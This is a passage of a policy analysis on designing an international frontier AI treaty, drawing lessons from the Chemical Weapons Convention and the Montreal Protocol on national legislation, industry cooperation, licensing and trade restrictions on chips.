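By the deadline, only eight more states had complete laws. The percentages understate the progress because new members usually joined without a law. The OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at its Twelfth Session* (2007) therefore recalculated the 2003 figure using the 2007 membership, which changed the rise from 9 percentage points to 14. The plain count is easier to interpret, and it rose by 26 states in just under four years.

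It is hard to tell how many of the 26 would have acted anyway. The OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) shows that the number of complete laws rose by 12 in the year before the plan, by one in the plan's first year and by seven in its second. The later report shows a rise of 13 in the year after the deadline and five in the next. The comparison is rough, because some of the early rise may reflect governments reporting laws they already had, but it gives no sign that the deadline produced a burst of legislation.

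The plan had a clearer effect on drafting. The OPCW had proposed or commented on 36 draft laws by October 2003 and 152 two years later. It received requests for help from 107 states and made 65 visits, 41 of them in 2005. On a typical visit, its experts worked on the bill and brought together the ministries that had to agree to it. The rise in complete laws after the deadline fits this timing, since a bill that experts corrected in 2005 might pass in 2006.

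The number of national authorities grew fastest, probably because a minister can often designate an existing office as the authority without going to parliament. By 2025 Somalia was the only party without a national authority. An authority with no statute behind it can correspond with the OPCW but cannot compel companies to act.

When the deadline passed, the parties chose more monitoring. The OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) repeated the duty to legislate, and the conference urged late states to report their progress. By August 2007, 101 of the 105 states without complete laws had reported. According to Scoop's *10 Conference Of States Parties to the OPCW*, one speaker had wanted the conference to go further, with another grace period for governments that were working conscientiously and separate measures for those that had declined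 to take "even the simplest steps". That distinction is sound, because offering help with drafting laws achieves nothing if a government does not answer letters.

Progress later slowed. The number of states with all seven initial measures rose from 107 in 2013 to 130 in 2025, or about two a year. At that rate, the remaining 63 would need more than 30 years.

### The American delay

The United States was three years late in declaring its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it had the lawyers, the money and a large chemical industry that supported the treaty.

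| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April 1997 | The United States ratifies the CWC |
| 29 April 1997 | The convention comes into force |
| 29 May 1997 | First declarations are due |
| 21 October 1998 | The implementing act becomes law |
| 30 December 1999 | The Commerce Department publishes its rules for companies |
| Spring 2000 | The United States declares its industry, and inspections of American plants begin |

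The US Senate passed a bill to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention within a month of ratification. The House then attached the legislation to a bill imposing sanctions on foreign firms that helped Iran's missile programme. President Clinton opposed the sanctions and vetoed the combined bill in June 1998. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act that October as part of a larger spending law.

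After the act passed, officials took another 14 months to write the rules on what companies had to report. In the meantime, international inspectors visited chemical plants in Europe and Japan but not those of American competitors, and other governments resented it. A similar delay under an AI treaty would do more damage, because if the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, it would fall to a twenty-seventh in three years.

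When Congress did legislate, it weakened what the United States had promised. Section 307 of the act lets the president refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The CWC gives states no such right. Section 304 forbids sending samples to any laboratory outside the country, which the Senate had already made a condition of its consent to ratification.

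Under the CWC, inspectors analyse samples on site where they can. If they need outside analysis, at least two laboratories approved by the OPCW must do it. The American rule means these laboratories must be in the United States. The United States has approved laboratories, so the analysis could go ahead, but a government that suspected it of cheating would have to trust results produced there.

No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody has tested the president's power to refuse one. Critics warned that other states would copy the clauses, which could do more harm than any single refusal. If every party kept a similar power, inspectors could enter a suspected site only when its government had decided they would find nothing important.

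The OPCW correctly lists the United States among the 130 states with complete laws, since the US act covers all seven measures on the checklist. However, the checklist does not record whether a law also weakens the treaty's requirements.

An AI statute could contain equivalents of both clauses. A rule against sending training records abroad would prevent inspectors from re-running a sample of the training on a cluster in a neutral country. A president with a veto would probably use it to keep inspectors out of military data centres, the sites other parties would most want to see. The treaty should therefore list every permitted ground for limiting an inspection and forbid parties to add others. It should also specify where inspectors may test the evidence. A state that refused those terms could negotiate openly before it joined.

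### Passing the law before ratifying

Unlike the United States, Britain legislated before ratifying the convention. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and the government ratified the next month. The act took effect that September, so British officials had their powers about seven months before the convention came into force. An AI treaty could require this order with a clause such as "A State may deposit its instrument of ratification only together with legislation that meets the requirements of Annex C."

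Someone has to check that each state's law contains the provisions listed in the annex. The international body's lawyers could do this and publish their opinion within, say, 60 days. They should check only for those provisions, because a general power to judge whether a law was good enough would invite political fights over admission.

This approach could delay the whole treaty if it cannot enter into force without particular countries. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs 44 named states to ratify it, and 30 years later it is still not in force. An AI treaty cannot work without the United States and China, so it cannot avoid this risk completely, but no other state should be able to delay its entry into force. Those two countries could deposit their statutes on the same day, so that neither has to restrain its companies while the other's legislature is still debating.

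A model law would help states legislate sooner. Many countries with no AI data centres would need only a few pages of law to ban unlicensed training, require a permit to import or assemble a covered cluster, give inspectors a right of entry and set penalties. Since the 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency has offered lighter duties to states with very little nuclear material. Its board tightened the terms in 2005 because the agency had few means of checking that a state still qualified. An AI treaty should end any lighter duties automatically when a state approves its first covered cluster.

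The timetable in the table is illustrative. The 120-day deadline comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues, who also describe reaching their full agreement in stages.

| Deadline | States with covered clusters | States with none |
|---|---|---|
| On ratification | Criminal ban, licensing powers and inspectors' right of entry, all in force | The short model law |
| After 120 days | First register of chips and sites | A report that there is nothing to declare |
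| After one year | First public report on licences, inspections and penalties | Proof that customs officers can stop an unapproved shipment of AI chips |
| If late | No new AI chips | No shipment large enough to create a covered cluster |

Small states will need help to meet these dates. Article VIII of the CWC, as quoted in OPCW (2015), makes technical assistance one of the secretariat's duties, so a government does not have to rely on another state's goodwill. An AI treaty should include the same duty and fund it from the regular budget. Sending a team of lawyers costs very little compared with a data centre. Experience from 2003 to 2007 suggests that this help leads to bills, but slowly.

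### Withholding chips from late states

Suspending a state's vote in a conference is a weak penalty if its government seldom attends. Losing the supply of AI chips would matter much more to a state that hopes to attract data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so a handful of exporting governments could enforce this penalty by requiring proof that the buyer's country has passed the required law before they approve a sale. The penalty would also reduce the danger directly, because a country without the law would not get the chips needed for frontier AI development.

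The rule has to cover renting chips as well as buying them. Otherwise, a company in a state that has not passed the promised law could rent 10,000 chips abroad, and its own government would have no power to question its directors.

Stopping deliveries does not affect chips already in the country. A state with 100,000 H100s could still host a 12-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so states with large data centres need to have their laws in force when they join. The threat would also put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on China, which makes its own. For these two, the best remedy is probably to let each suspend its own limits, after a short period of notice, if the other repeals its law or fails to replace one that a court has struck down.

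Exporting governments might use the rule to favour their allies. To prevent this, the international body should use the published checklist to decide whether a state's law is missing, and exporters should have to resume sales as soon as the state passes the law. Lawful businesses and universities would still suffer for their parliament's delay, which is a good reason to let small shipments continue.

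### Whether gaps matter where there are few chips

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, and countries likely to host large data centres have a fairly reassuring record under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The United States, China, Britain, France, Norway, Japan, South Korea, India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all report complete chemical weapons laws. The 27 parties without a reported law are mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific, so it may seem wasteful to press Tuvalu for an AI statute.

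The strength of this argument depends on the ban threshold. Based on the chip price and power figures given earlier, a developer would need the following hardware to finish a prohibited run in 90 days.

| Ban threshold | H100s needed | Approximate chip cost | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | $4 million | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | $400 million | 20 megawatts |

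A cluster of 130 chips could run in an office building in almost any capital city. A treaty that bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP therefore needs a law in nearly every country, or at least very tight control of chip shipments. If the ban started at 10²⁶ FLOP, fewer countries could host a prohibited run at short notice, and satellites or power records would be more likely to reveal the site.

The list of countries that host frontier AI development can change faster than parliaments can pass laws. In 2024, xAI equipped a former factory in Memphis with 100,000 H100 chips in about four months. Engineers would not need to emigrate to use a new data centre abroad, because they can control it remotely. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect the next developer to catch up within a couple of years if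 both countries stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere. Daley, whose model agreement has only two parties, also accepts that a real one would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services.

Other countries' laws can fill part of the gap. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a company cannot move chips abroad without the international body's approval, so the exporting state can block the shipment. A developer's home state can also prosecute its own citizens and companies for what they do abroad. Under the CWC, 132 parties report criminal laws that fully cover their citizens abroad. But these powers do not reach smuggled chips or a local company with local staff. Officials in the home state would also need evidence from a country whose police had no legal basis for collecting it.

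States should therefore face legislative deadlines that depend on how soon they could host a dangerous training run, not only on how many chips they have today. Iceland would have one of the earliest deadlines. It has plentiful electricity and an established data-centre industry, and it has been a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 without completing the legislation the treaty requires. If it took as long to pass an AI law, a developer refused a licence in Norway could rent data-centre space near Reykjavik, and the Icelandic police would have no offence to investigate.

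## Securing the cooperation of AI companies

A frontier AI treaty would pass more easily with the industry's support, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did in the US Senate, but AI companies have much more to lose than chemical companies did. On 15 April 1997, nine days before the Senate voted on the convention, the main lobby group of the American chemical industry urged senators to approve it, even though it would bring foreign inspectors and new paperwork to the group's members. The group's support made it harder for opponents to argue that the treaty would ruin American business.

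### Why the chemical industry helped

The Chemical Manufacturers Association's roughly 190 members accounted for more than 90% of US capacity to make basic chemicals. Its president, Frederick Webber, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1997 that the industry had worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention with Republican and Democratic administrations for 20 years. Negotiators did not finish the text until 1992, so companies could influence the draft. They helped write the rules on records and inspections and then tested them repeatedly. Webber called the protection of confidential business information the industry's top priority, and pressure from the industry did much to shape the convention's secrecy rules.

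Early consultation also limited the burden on industry. Officials expected the Chemical Weapons Convention to cover about 2,000 American companies, of which roughly 1,800 would only have to report their production as a range on a three-page form. About 140 would file more detailed reports, and inspectors would make about 40 routine visits a year. Oil refineries, plastics makers and breweries were exempt.

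Trial inspections showed that companies had reason to worry about spying. Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, described exercises at two chemical plants in which analysts tested soil and water from outside the buildings. At one plant, they could detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production had ended. At the other, they identified the product and some details of how the company made it. Bailey opposed the treaty and thought spying would be easy. But negotiators had already limited the substances that inspectors could look for with their instruments, and a 1993 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, concluded that companies could manage the risk if they prepared well.

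Reputation probably mattered too, though this motive is harder to document. The chemical industry had once lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons. It later lost public trust over Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Helping to abolish chemical weapons was a way to win some of that trust back.

Companies also had a commercial reason to want ratification, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with states that have not joined. A White House fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, cites the CMA's estimate that these restrictions could put $600 million of sales a year at risk. That was about 1% of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports. The potential loss was a good reason to lobby in 1997, but it cannot explain why companies had begun helping much earlier.

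Some critics questioned the CMA's motive for supporting the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the CMA hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber told senators that such charges were shameful. However, the Office of Technology Assessment expected the treaty to loosen some export controls eventually, and thought this gave the industry a strong incentive to support it. The critics may therefore have been partly right about the motive. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect companies to want something in return for their support, and should decide early what they can safely offer.

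### The firms that objected

Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, made none of the chemicals on the convention's lists but would still have to declare its plant. Its vice president, Ralph Johnson, didn't mind the paperwork, but the danger was that an inspector who watched a reactor would learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst and ingredients. A speciality firm's methods were most of what it owned, while a large producer of common plastics could tolerate this disclosure because its methods were already for sale.

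Sterling Chemicals expected to spend $200,000 to $300,000 on preparing for and managing a single inspection. Yet one of its leaders also signed the CMA's letter of support that week. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, estimated its compliance costs at up to $500,000 a year for three refineries. Wayne Spears, who owned a pipe-fittings company with 1,100 employees, told the Senate committee that uncertainty about the treaty had put a planned expansion on hold. Senator Joe Biden replied that the company would face no routine inspections.

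Some of the opposition thus came from firms that had misunderstood the rules, and better outreach might have prevented it. Small firms were also less hostile than the hearing suggested. The trade association for speciality chemical makers, whose 260 members were typically small businesses, supported ratification. But Johnson's objection was sound, and a very similar one applies to AI. A start-up with one unusual training method would lose more from a leak than a company whose advantage is owning 100,000 chips.

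### Why AI companies have more to lose

The CWC banned chemical weapons, which American chemical companies did not sell, and regulated some of the ingredients, which they did sell. A frontier AI treaty would regulate the AI industry's main product. Almost every important model that OpenAI or Anthropic trains would need a licence, and the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave companies with only their existing models to sell. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres because they expect to build better ones.

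AI negotiators have an easier task in two respects. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so officials could consult all of them. Some of the executives also say that their technology is dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". A company that would like to slow down but fears its rivals has a reason to want a treaty that binds them too.

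Large developers could quite plausibly support licensing, because they already test their models and work with outside assessors, and a licence would oblige careless competitors to do the same. But they would resist long delays, foreign access to their code and any licence that a minister could withdraw without giving reasons.

Companies' support for a ban would depend largely on the compute threshold at which it applied. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop frontier developers' main work, and governments should expect to legislate over their objections. A threshold well above the largest current training runs would block only future products. Companies would still disagree about it, because the leader would reach the limit first and its rivals could use the time to catch up. Like doubtful governments, companies might more readily accept a pause that begins only after a dangerous test result.

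Drafters could start on the practical questions before settling that one. Following the example of the chemical industry's trials, they could run mock inspections in data centres, at small developers as well as large ones, while the treaty text can still change. A trial would show whether inspectors could confirm a compute total without learning the training method, and would give companies less reason to fear inspections.

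### What companies have signed and proposed

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal AI law. The law would make the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws federal and override the state versions, according to Khan's clause-by-clause reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers would publish safety frameworks and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate frontier models before release.

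Developers would have to undergo the evaluation, but the centre could not block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This falls well short of a licence, because a company could fail the evaluation and still lawfully sell the model. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, is stricter. It draws on aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. This would be close to a release licence, though it would not cover training.

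On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The companies were already taking some of these steps. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility of putting the steps into law later.

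The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Developers that sign it promise to disclose their models' known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to maintain ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment could cover licence conditions, but only in countries that set them. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification but does not specify who would verify what.

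The first states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian and Dutch lists of companies both include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, but only the Canadian list includes Sakana AI. More governments joined later in November.

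According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the important non-signatories were the United States, China, Google and Meta, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Neither published list includes xAI or any Chinese developer. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it has no means of enforcement.

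| Text | Companies behind it | Kind of commitment | Could a government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Voluntary promise | No new power |
| Paris Call | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and others | Voluntary promise, made with several governments | No new power |
| OpenAI's blueprint | OpenAI | Proposed American law | Not through the evaluation before release |
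| Anthropic's framework | Anthropic | Proposed American law | Yes, if the model fails its tests |

Neither signed text creates a duty under international law, and both blueprints concern domestic legislation. Even the requests that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic made at the UN in September fall far short of accepting a foreign inspector or a treaty limit on training. Google and Meta signed the accord in Washington but not the declaration in Paris. They may have been wary of foreign regulation, or they may have been deferring to the American government.

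Voluntary promises also have a poor record. ARI reports that over the past two years, each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments. Negotiators can fairly use a company's promises to show that a duty is practical, but should not treat those promises as consent to be bound by it.

### Whether licensing protects large companies

A week before Webber testified, the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that big companies' skill in dealing with governments acts as "a sort of barrier to entry" for smaller ones. Critics of AI licensing fear the same effect, as well as regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the companies it oversees.

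Cost is the easier part of this objection to test. There are no good estimates yet of what a frontier AI licence would cost, so the table uses the middle of Sterling's range, $250,000 for one inspection in 1997, and compares it with the cost of renting H100s at $3 an hour.

| Training run | Chip rental | A fixed cost of $250,000 as a share of the rental |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | $8,400 | About 3,000% |
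| 10²⁴ FLOP | $840,000 | 30% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $84 million | 0.3% |

The true cost for AI could be several times higher, because strong security against theft is expensive, but the pattern would be similar. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the price of the chips already keeps small firms out, and a licence adds little to that barrier. At the MIRI drafts' oversight threshold of 10²² FLOP, the same procedure would cost about 30 times as much as the training run and would end most small projects. The entrenchment objection is therefore strong against a low licensing threshold and fairly weak against a high one.

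Companies can capture a regulator wherever the threshold is set. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the federal centre would develop its test methods with the companies it tests. Khan points out that a body free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. The chemical industry's role in writing the CWC carried the same risk, but chemical companies did not want to make the banned weapons, whereas AI companies would be advising on limits to their own products.

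### Open-weight developers

Licence conditions could harm open-weight developers even if the licence were free. The minimum criteria suggested earlier would require a developer to protect its model's parameters and to be able to withdraw access. A company that publishes the parameters can do neither, so the criteria, if applied literally, would ban every open-weight release above the licensing threshold.

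In the Paris Call, developers acknowledge the danger that people will remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which means altering the model's parameters so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. But they also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development for research and safety. Hugging Face and Mistral AI, which both depend on open models, signed that passage.

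One workable rule would be for an authority to test each open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If the altered model posed little danger, the developer could publish the weights. Otherwise, the developer could offer the model only through its own servers. This would still favour closed companies, which can sell a dangerous model behind safeguards and correct mistakes later. But open release is riskier, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The disadvantage to open developers justifies setting the threshold high enough to spare harmless models, but not exempting open-weight models altogether.

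### Exemptions, fees and appeals

Small chemical firms got most of their protection from exemptions. An AI treaty could likewise excuse small companies from company-wide audits, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would. It should not excuse them from the ban or from declaring a large training run, since a small company can rent as many chips as a large one. A sharp cut-off also creates what Khan calls a tollbooth, where a growing start-up suddenly has to pay for audits and evaluations as it reaches the frontier. The state could reduce this expense by carrying out a company's first assessment itself. Khan thinks government assessment might be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private market, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

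Fees can scale with the size of the training run. A charge of 1% of the chip rental would come to $8,400 for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and $840,000 for one of 10²⁶. Scaling the fee would not reduce the time a start-up's engineers spend on the application, which may be the larger burden. If the authority kept the fees, it would depend on a handful of companies for nearly all its income and would therefore be reluctant to refuse their applications. The money should go to the treasury instead, with parliament setting the authority's budget separately.

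Appeal to an independent tribunal would help a small developer that suspected officials of favouring its rivals. The tribunal would need its own technical advisers with no financial interest in any AI company, and it should be able to order the licensing authority to pay a successful applicant's costs. Large firms would also appeal, and could afford to do so more often.

Appeals against individual decisions cannot correct criteria that the largest companies have written for themselves, so the authority should publish draft criteria, take comments from small and open-weight developers as well as the largest companies, and give reasons for each change. Companies could supply evidence at every stage, but only officials should vote on the final criteria.

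## Using trade restrictions on states that stay outside

A developer that no state party will license could move to a country that never joined the treaty. It would still need advanced chips, which only a few countries make. If those countries join, they can refuse to sell chips to any state that stays outside. This makes prohibited training harder to move abroad and gives governments that want chips a reason to join.

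*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the talks on a plastics treaty, distinguishes the aim of attracting members from that of stopping outsiders from benefiting from restraint they do not share. The two aims can call for different rules. Parties only need to control hardware that could carry out training to stop it from moving to outside states, but they might also withhold harmless things that outsiders want in order to attract members.

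### Precedents in chemicals and refrigerators

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has stricter trade rules for more dangerous chemicals.

| Chemicals | Trade with non-parties | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | Banned | 29 April 1997 |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | Banned in both directions | 29 April 2000, with end-use certificates required until then |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Allowed with an end-use certificate | 29 April 1997 |

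The importing government issues the certificate, in which it must name the users, list the quantities and uses, and promise that nobody will resell the chemicals or use them for weapons, according to the convention's text, published by the OPCW. The three-year delay for Schedule 2 gave governments time to join before they lost their supplies. The parties later exempted weak mixtures and consumer goods packaged for retail sale.

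The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also restricts products. Its main targets were CFCs, once the standard coolants in refrigerators, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The dates below come from *Article 4*, the UN Environment Programme's copy of the trade rules, and the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), except those for methyl bromide and HFCs, which are based on when the relevant amendments take effect.

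| Controlled item | Imports from non-parties banned | Exports to non-parties banned |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | 1 January 1990 | 1 January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HBFCs | June 1995 | June 1995 |
| Methyl bromide | November 2000 | November 2000 |
| HCFCs | 1 January 2004 | 1 January 2004 |
| HFCs | 1 January 2033 | 1 January 2033 |
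| Listed products containing the main CFCs or halons, such as refrigerators | May 1993 | No ban |

The original text, also published by UNEP, barred only developing-country parties from exporting to non-parties. Later amendments extended the ban to every party.

Some of Article 4's details would suit an AI treaty. A non-party can keep trading if it stays within the protocol's limits and submits data to prove it. This helps a government that accepts the rules but cannot get the treaty through its parliament. A party that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals the amendment added. Parties to an AI treaty could similarly withhold the newest chips from a state that had not accepted a lower threshold.

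In 1993, the parties to the Montreal Protocol dropped a plan to restrict goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, because the traces were expensive or impossible to detect. A ban on importing software written by an unlicensed model would probably fail for the same reason.

### Whether the restrictions made states join

South Korea is the best evidence that the Montreal Protocol's trade rules worked. It made 36% of the ozone-damaging chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But its electronics industry exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, and the protocol threatened access to its main markets in the United States and Europe. Korea joined in 1992. The OECD notes that early estimates of Korea's costs of switching far exceeded the aid it could expect, so aid alone is unlikely to explain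 why it joined.

Aid mattered more than trade restrictions for other countries. The 1987 Montreal Protocol already included the trade rules, but apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover their extra costs. India and China had made clear that they would not join without money. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million reserved for those two countries. Developing countries also had ten extra years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and cheaper substitutes were arriving faster than expected.

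Some companies wanted the protocol to spread. Rabe (2026) describes how firms with patents on the next generation of coolants saw an advantage in its mix of trade restrictions and subsidies. AI has no obvious equivalent of a safer coolant. The closest might be a chip that can prove what it has computed, since its maker would gain from a treaty that required such chips.

Statistical studies disagree about how much states influenced one another's decisions to ratify the Montreal Protocol. *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) used ratification dates to estimate whether each decision sped up or delayed the next. According to *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), Wagner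 found that early members led others to join because of the trade ban. Wagner's approach seems better suited to the question, since a ban that costs outsiders more as membership rises should affect when states join.

Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that national income and tastes explained most of the cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s. That suggests many early members would have made their cuts without the treaty. But those cuts came before the import ban began in 1990, so they are weak evidence about the countries that joined later.

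According to Brack, the negotiators, looking back, disagreed about the main aim of the trade rules. Some thought it was to attract members, while others thought it was to stop industry from relocating and that higher membership was a side effect.

The evidence on the CWC is weaker. Two OPCW officials wrote in the WTO's account of the convention that its trade measures had helped to promote universal membership, but they did not test this claim. The prospect of lost sales did give American chemical companies a reason to lobby for ratification. Trade restrictions have not been enough to bring in Egypt, Israel or North Korea, whose governments have military reasons for staying out. An AI trade ban would probably also do more to attract states that want data centres than states that want a weapon.

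### What the MIRI paper would restrict

Under Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, AI chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval, so the technical body should allow them unless there is a reason not to. Sales to non-parties have a presumption of denial.

| Input | Transfer between parties | Transfer to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
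| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs the agreement of the whole executive council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation |
| Rented chips in a party's data centre | Allowed, under monitoring | Allowed, under monitoring; the drafters suggest a possible ban |
| Access to models over the internet | No rule | No rule; the drafters suggest a possible ban |
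| Downloads of existing open-weight models | No rule | No rule |

The equipment rule is stricter because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. Since the council consists of the United States and China, each could veto the other's purchases. Read literally, the rule also covers sales within a country, so China could stop an American factory from buying an American machine for making AI chips. Neither government is likely to accept that. A narrower rule would require the council's consent only for exports to countries that do not already make advanced chips.

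The draft's definition of "advanced" chips covers every chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which reached the market around 2011. That includes the main processors in almost every phone and many of the chips in new cars. A definition this broad gives the parties enormous leverage over outsiders, but it would burden the technical body with millions of harmless sales. Belfield would restrict only state-of-the-art AI chips, about one in 400,000 chips. The narrower list looks better for a first treaty, because customs officers could enforce it and fewer governments would have a grievance.

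Most other proposals leave more of this trade open. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that three would control exports of AI chips. Only the one by Scher and colleagues would also control other chips or restrict cloud access for non-parties, and the cloud restriction appears only as an option in its commentary.

Renting chips to outsiders is fairly safe if inspectors monitor the data centre, because they could detect a prohibited run whoever the customer was. But a country that can rent all the chips it needs has less reason to join. Parties could let non-parties rent chips to run existing models, but not to train new ones of any size.

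Model access is harder to restrict by country. Anthropic, for example, had no reliable way to exclude foreigners from two of its models in June 2026. Blocking a whole country's internet addresses is simpler, but users can disguise their location. Such a block would also cut off doctors and schools that have no say in their government's treaty policy, so parties should probably reserve it for states that host prohibited training.

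### When joining pays

Suppose that having as many advanced chips as it can use is worth $10 billion a year to a country. Joining costs it $3 billion a year in inspections, staff and lost business from developers who want looser rules. Parties trade chips only with parties, and non-parties only with non-parties. Let *p* be the share of the full $10 billion that the country can get with chips from parties, and *q* the share it can get with chips from elsewhere. Joining pays if:

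(p − q) × $10 billion > $3 billion

| Who makes the chips | *p* | *q* | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only parties | 100% | 0% | $7 billion | $0 | Join |
| Parties, and a weak supplier outside | 100% | 40% | $7 billion | $4 billion | Join |
| Parties, and a strong supplier outside | 100% | 80% | $7 billion | $8 billion | Stay out |
| Half the supply inside, half outside | 50% | 50% | $2 billion | $5 billion | Stay out |

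Joining costs a state 30% of what the parties' chips are worth to it, so it will stay out if an outside supplier can provide more than 70% of that value. In the third row, $2 billion a year in aid would raise the value of joining to $9 billion, and the state would join. Unrestricted cloud rental makes joining less attractive. A non-party that could get $8 billion of value from chips rented in the parties' data centres would stay out, even if the parties made every chip.

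The last row shows why a trade ban can fail at the start. When few suppliers have joined, a country loses more than it gains by joining, so nobody else joins. Once most suppliers have joined, the same country wants to join too. Barrett and Dannenberg call this a coordination game with a tipping point and tested a version of it in a laboratory. Groups tried linking trade to cooperation less often when the link took effect only after enough players had voted for it than when any single player could impose it, but they coordinated more reliably and did better overall. A chip ban could therefore begin once the states that make, say, 90% of advanced AI chips have ratified.

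The example also assumes that non-parties do not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg show that retaliation makes it more likely that nobody joins. Retaliation is a real risk for chip restrictions. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned US-bound exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

An export ban covers only the first sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the American chip controls depend on officials to confirm who uses a chip after the sale, spot shipments diverted through third countries and stop restricted customers from renting chips, but give them no way to do any of this. In 2024, Belfield cited assessments that smuggling was relatively small, but Scher and colleagues later estimated that at least 100,000 H100s had been smuggled into China,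 which suggests a larger problem. A treaty would need the chip tracking already described, starting at the factory.

Belfield also argues that states cannot stockpile advanced chips for long, because better ones soon make them uncompetitive. That is true for a company trying to lead the market, but a country denied new chips could still use its old ones to train a model above a fixed ban threshold, even if it could not reach the frontier. A thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP as quickly in 2035 as they would today, and better training methods would make the resulting model more capable.

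China is the most likely second supplier. Belfield's agreement would start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and might leave China outside. These five have a strong position because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print them. But Scher and colleagues note that China already makes some notable AI chips. American controls have given China a powerful reason to make more, and a treaty that excluded it would give it more customers among the other excluded states.

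If China joined, the two largest chip powers could apply the same rule to everyone else, and *q* would fall close to zero. The trade ban therefore works much better if the United States and China impose it together than as a way of forcing China to join. China would need some other reason to join, such as limits on American developers.

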